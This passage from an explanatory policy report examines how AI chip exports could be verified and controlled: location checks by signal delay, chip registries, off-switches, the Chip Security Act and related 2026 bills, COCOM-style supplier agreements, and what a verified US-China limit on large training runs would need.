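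The check would help with a case like Megaspeed, where investigators in three countries needed to know whether servers were still in Malaysia. It would not show who was using the servers, because a chip rented to a Chinese developer sends the same reply as one rented to a Malaysian bank. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the check also misses chips diverted before installation, since a chip in a crate sends no reply.

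Cost is not a serious objection. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while Ansari gives less than $1 million for the whole system over several years. Both estimates come from the same earlier study, but even the higher one is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia is already building a version that customers can choose to use on its Blackwell chips.

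#### What else a chip could do

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related measures and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, not test results. The table gives six of the ratings.

| Measure | What it would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Record who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
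| Location check by signal delay | Show that a working chip is near a landmark | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Let an inspector check how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Off-switch | Stop a chip whose licence has lapsed | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Let several governments each refuse a training run | Speculative |

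An H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and software can access them. A meter that an unwilling owner could not falsify is much harder to build. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one.

Work on off-switches for chips is still at an early stage. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for the circuits needed to resist a determined attack.

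#### Security, privacy and trust

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker who holds a chip might extract its secret key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer with the key in Kuala Lumpur to answer the landmark while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical quirks that are harder to copy than a key. In small tests, they recognised the same chip with up to 100% accuracy.

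Alpay and Alpay also told two chips apart perfectly by timing how long each took to reach different parts of its memory. But the chips were different products, so the result is weak evidence that the method could distinguish thousands of chips of the same model.

Ansari argues that a check must cost a company more to defeat than to obey and must leave evidence when a government tampers with it, but need not be unbreakable. A government laboratory could open up a few chips but hardly 100,000, so the government would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect every chip at once.

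A smuggler could more easily block the landmark's messages. BIS would then know that something was wrong, but the chip would keep working. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore discusses future chips that a regulator could lock remotely if they were found in a forbidden place.

Remote disablement would make chips harder for foreign buyers to trust. A hospital or ministry in Brazil might accept a chip that reveals its rough location, but would have good reason to refuse one that the US government could switch off. In July 2025, while American legislators were calling for location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip. Ansari rates remote disablement as technically in need of research and politically speculative.

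Privacy is a smaller concern for location checks, since they reveal only a chip's distance from the landmark. Metering and training records reveal much more, including how large a developer's next model is and when it may be ready, so a developer would worry about who could read them.

A simpler check needs no new technology. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy. If an operator had diverted 5% of its chips, 50 such requests would have about a 92% chance of exposing at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). Removing chips for inspection should be practical, since data centres already swap out faulty ones. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, and the check would only work on operators that care about their future supply of chips.

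These measures would let BIS follow a chip even when its holder has never dealt with an American company. They would not help with Huawei's chips and would do little about Nvidia chips already smuggled into China, whose owners have no reason to install the update.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill to require such checks. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had diverted the chip.

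That version did not require location checks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a timed signal, so the law's effect would depend on which mechanisms Commerce chose. The office expected BIS to need only ten more employees.

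In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a company might have time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the New York case support the objection. An earlier draft gave Commerce 180 days, and Rehman blames industry pressure for the longer deadline.

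Trade associations have called location checks untested and asked for years of further review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that Nvidia itself has called the software "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s. Both claims can be true, because a prototype running on a cooperative owner's chip is little evidence of how well the check would work against a smuggler.

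### Agreement among suppliers

American law cannot require a location check on a chip designed and made without American technology. That gap would matter much less if all the countries able to make such chips, or the machines for making them, jointly refused to sell to a customer.

The United States and its allies did something similar during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in 1950 without a founding treaty. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries. An exception for a sensitive item needed every member's agreement, so one government could veto another's sale.

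COCOM had no inspectors or courts and relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false paperwork to supply the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. When the sale became public in 1987, Congress threatened Toshiba's access to the American market. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and tightened its export law.

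The members dissolved COCOM in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. A government that refuses a sale informs the others, and any of them may still approve it. A single objection can no longer stop a sale, as it could at COCOM, but it can keep a new item off the list, which is how Russia has been able to block controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

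Smaller groups of countries have cooperated without Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 39 countries coordinated their controls on exports to Russia. Since September 2024, BIS has let exporters send some advanced chipmaking and quantum items without a licence to countries with matching controls. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains whose early signatories included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. None of these arrangements lets one government veto another's sale.

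A club like COCOM would reach companies that the foreign direct product rule can miss, such as a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that stopped using American technology. It could also start with few members, because only a handful of countries had factories able to make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen such factories. In 1962, by contrast, half of Europe could make steel pipes.

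The members would still have to agree on the danger. COCOM's members faced an army across the German border and depended on American protection, whereas today's suppliers sell a lot to China and disagree about how much it threatens them. Even a complete agreement would not cover Huawei and SMIC, which already have chipmaking machines and are learning to build replacements.

### The chip bills in Congress

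The MATCH Act would press allies harder to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes it, along with two other chip bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to including them in July.

On 9 December 2026, none of the three was law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text the day before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, approved it on 3 December. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) predicted that Congress would pass the bill within days. The president would then have to sign it. A year earlier, the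 White House had supported Nvidia's campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and require businesses to track their chips. It quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would only have allowed it to.

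McGuire says that negotiators softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still bar companies from using American technology in exports to China of several advanced tools that they may now sell there. A Dutch toolmaker could then lose a sale that its own government allowed, which would make the Act more like the pipeline order of 1982 than like COCOM.

The three bills would place new limits on different parties. The MATCH Act targets foreign toolmakers, and the Chip Security Act targets whoever holds a chip after its sale. The AI Overwatch Act would mostly limit the president, who could no longer offer Blackwell chips to China in a trade negotiation while the ban lasted.

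### Agreement with China

Unlike the United States, China can inspect Moonshot's data centres, fine the company or arrest its managers. In a case that affected Meta, it barred the founders of Manus from leaving the country. An agreement under which China limited its own developers would therefore solve the enforcement problem, if China kept to it.

The two governments talked about AI twice in late 2026 without agreeing on any such limit. When the presidents met at the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They did agree to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

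Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A human could be "involved" by choosing a target or by clicking to approve a list of them. The understanding also doesn't limit what anyone may build. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two presidents as far apart on wider rules.

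#### What a verified limit would need

Suppose the two countries agreed that no developer would use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model without notifying both governments. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so a training run of that size takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

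A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to finish the training run secretly in 100 days. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Electricity records or infrared satellite images could reveal a site of that size, but not whether it was training a model or doing other computing, such as weather forecasting.

The cheat could instead use 29 sites with 1,000 chips each. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this will work for the largest models, but if it does, a search for large buildings will miss some violations. Better training methods would create a similar problem more slowly, because a developer could train a dangerous model with fewer operations and stay under the limit. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

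Inspectors would also have to check what the declared data centres were doing. In one proposal, a developer saves copies of its model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors pick one of these intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy at its start and check whether it produces the next saved copy. The rerun would need computers that both countries trusted, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet made the method both efficient and provably secure.

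Every chip would have to be counted, including Huawei's. China would have to build comparable meters into its own chips and let Americans examine them, and the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into data centres that also serve its armed forces. Neither government has offered anything close to this.

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the furthest from ready, and fears that they may arrive after chipmaking has spread to more countries. This is a strong reason to start the research early, but a weaker reason to wait for the tools before making any agreement, because registries, power monitoring and inspections could already support a crude limit on the largest sites.

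Advocates of a treaty often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive, countable and difficult to make, but they give off no radiation that border guards could detect. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the agency also failed seriously in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when it concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. It has since drawn on much broader information about each country.

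#### Why a treaty binds the state

A treaty between the United States and China would normally bind the Chinese government rather than Moonshot directly. China would then make and enforce rules for companies under its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, explicitly requires each member to forbid people on its territory to do what the treaty bans, to back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad.

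Because Chinese officials would do the enforcing, the United States would no longer need to find something that a Chinese company feared losing, as it does under the foreign direct product rule. China could enforce the agreed rule against the tenant in Malaysia through the headquarters of the tenant's parent company, but it would need Malaysia's consent to inspect the data centre, so ideally Malaysia would join too.

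The weakness of such an agreement is that a government can fail to enforce a rule as promised, or can break the rule itself. A state laboratory that trained a forbidden model would not need to fear its own country's police. If China cheated, the United States could publish the evidence, withdraw from the agreement or cut off more supplies, which are roughly the options it has now.

Some countries would probably stay out of the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A country that refused to sign could invite developers to move there, although they would still need chips. Two governments that wanted the treaty to work could put far more pressure on that country together than either could alone.

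A limit on large training runs would also leave out smaller developers, criminals who adapt an existing model, and anyone running a copy of Kimi K3 they had already downloaded.
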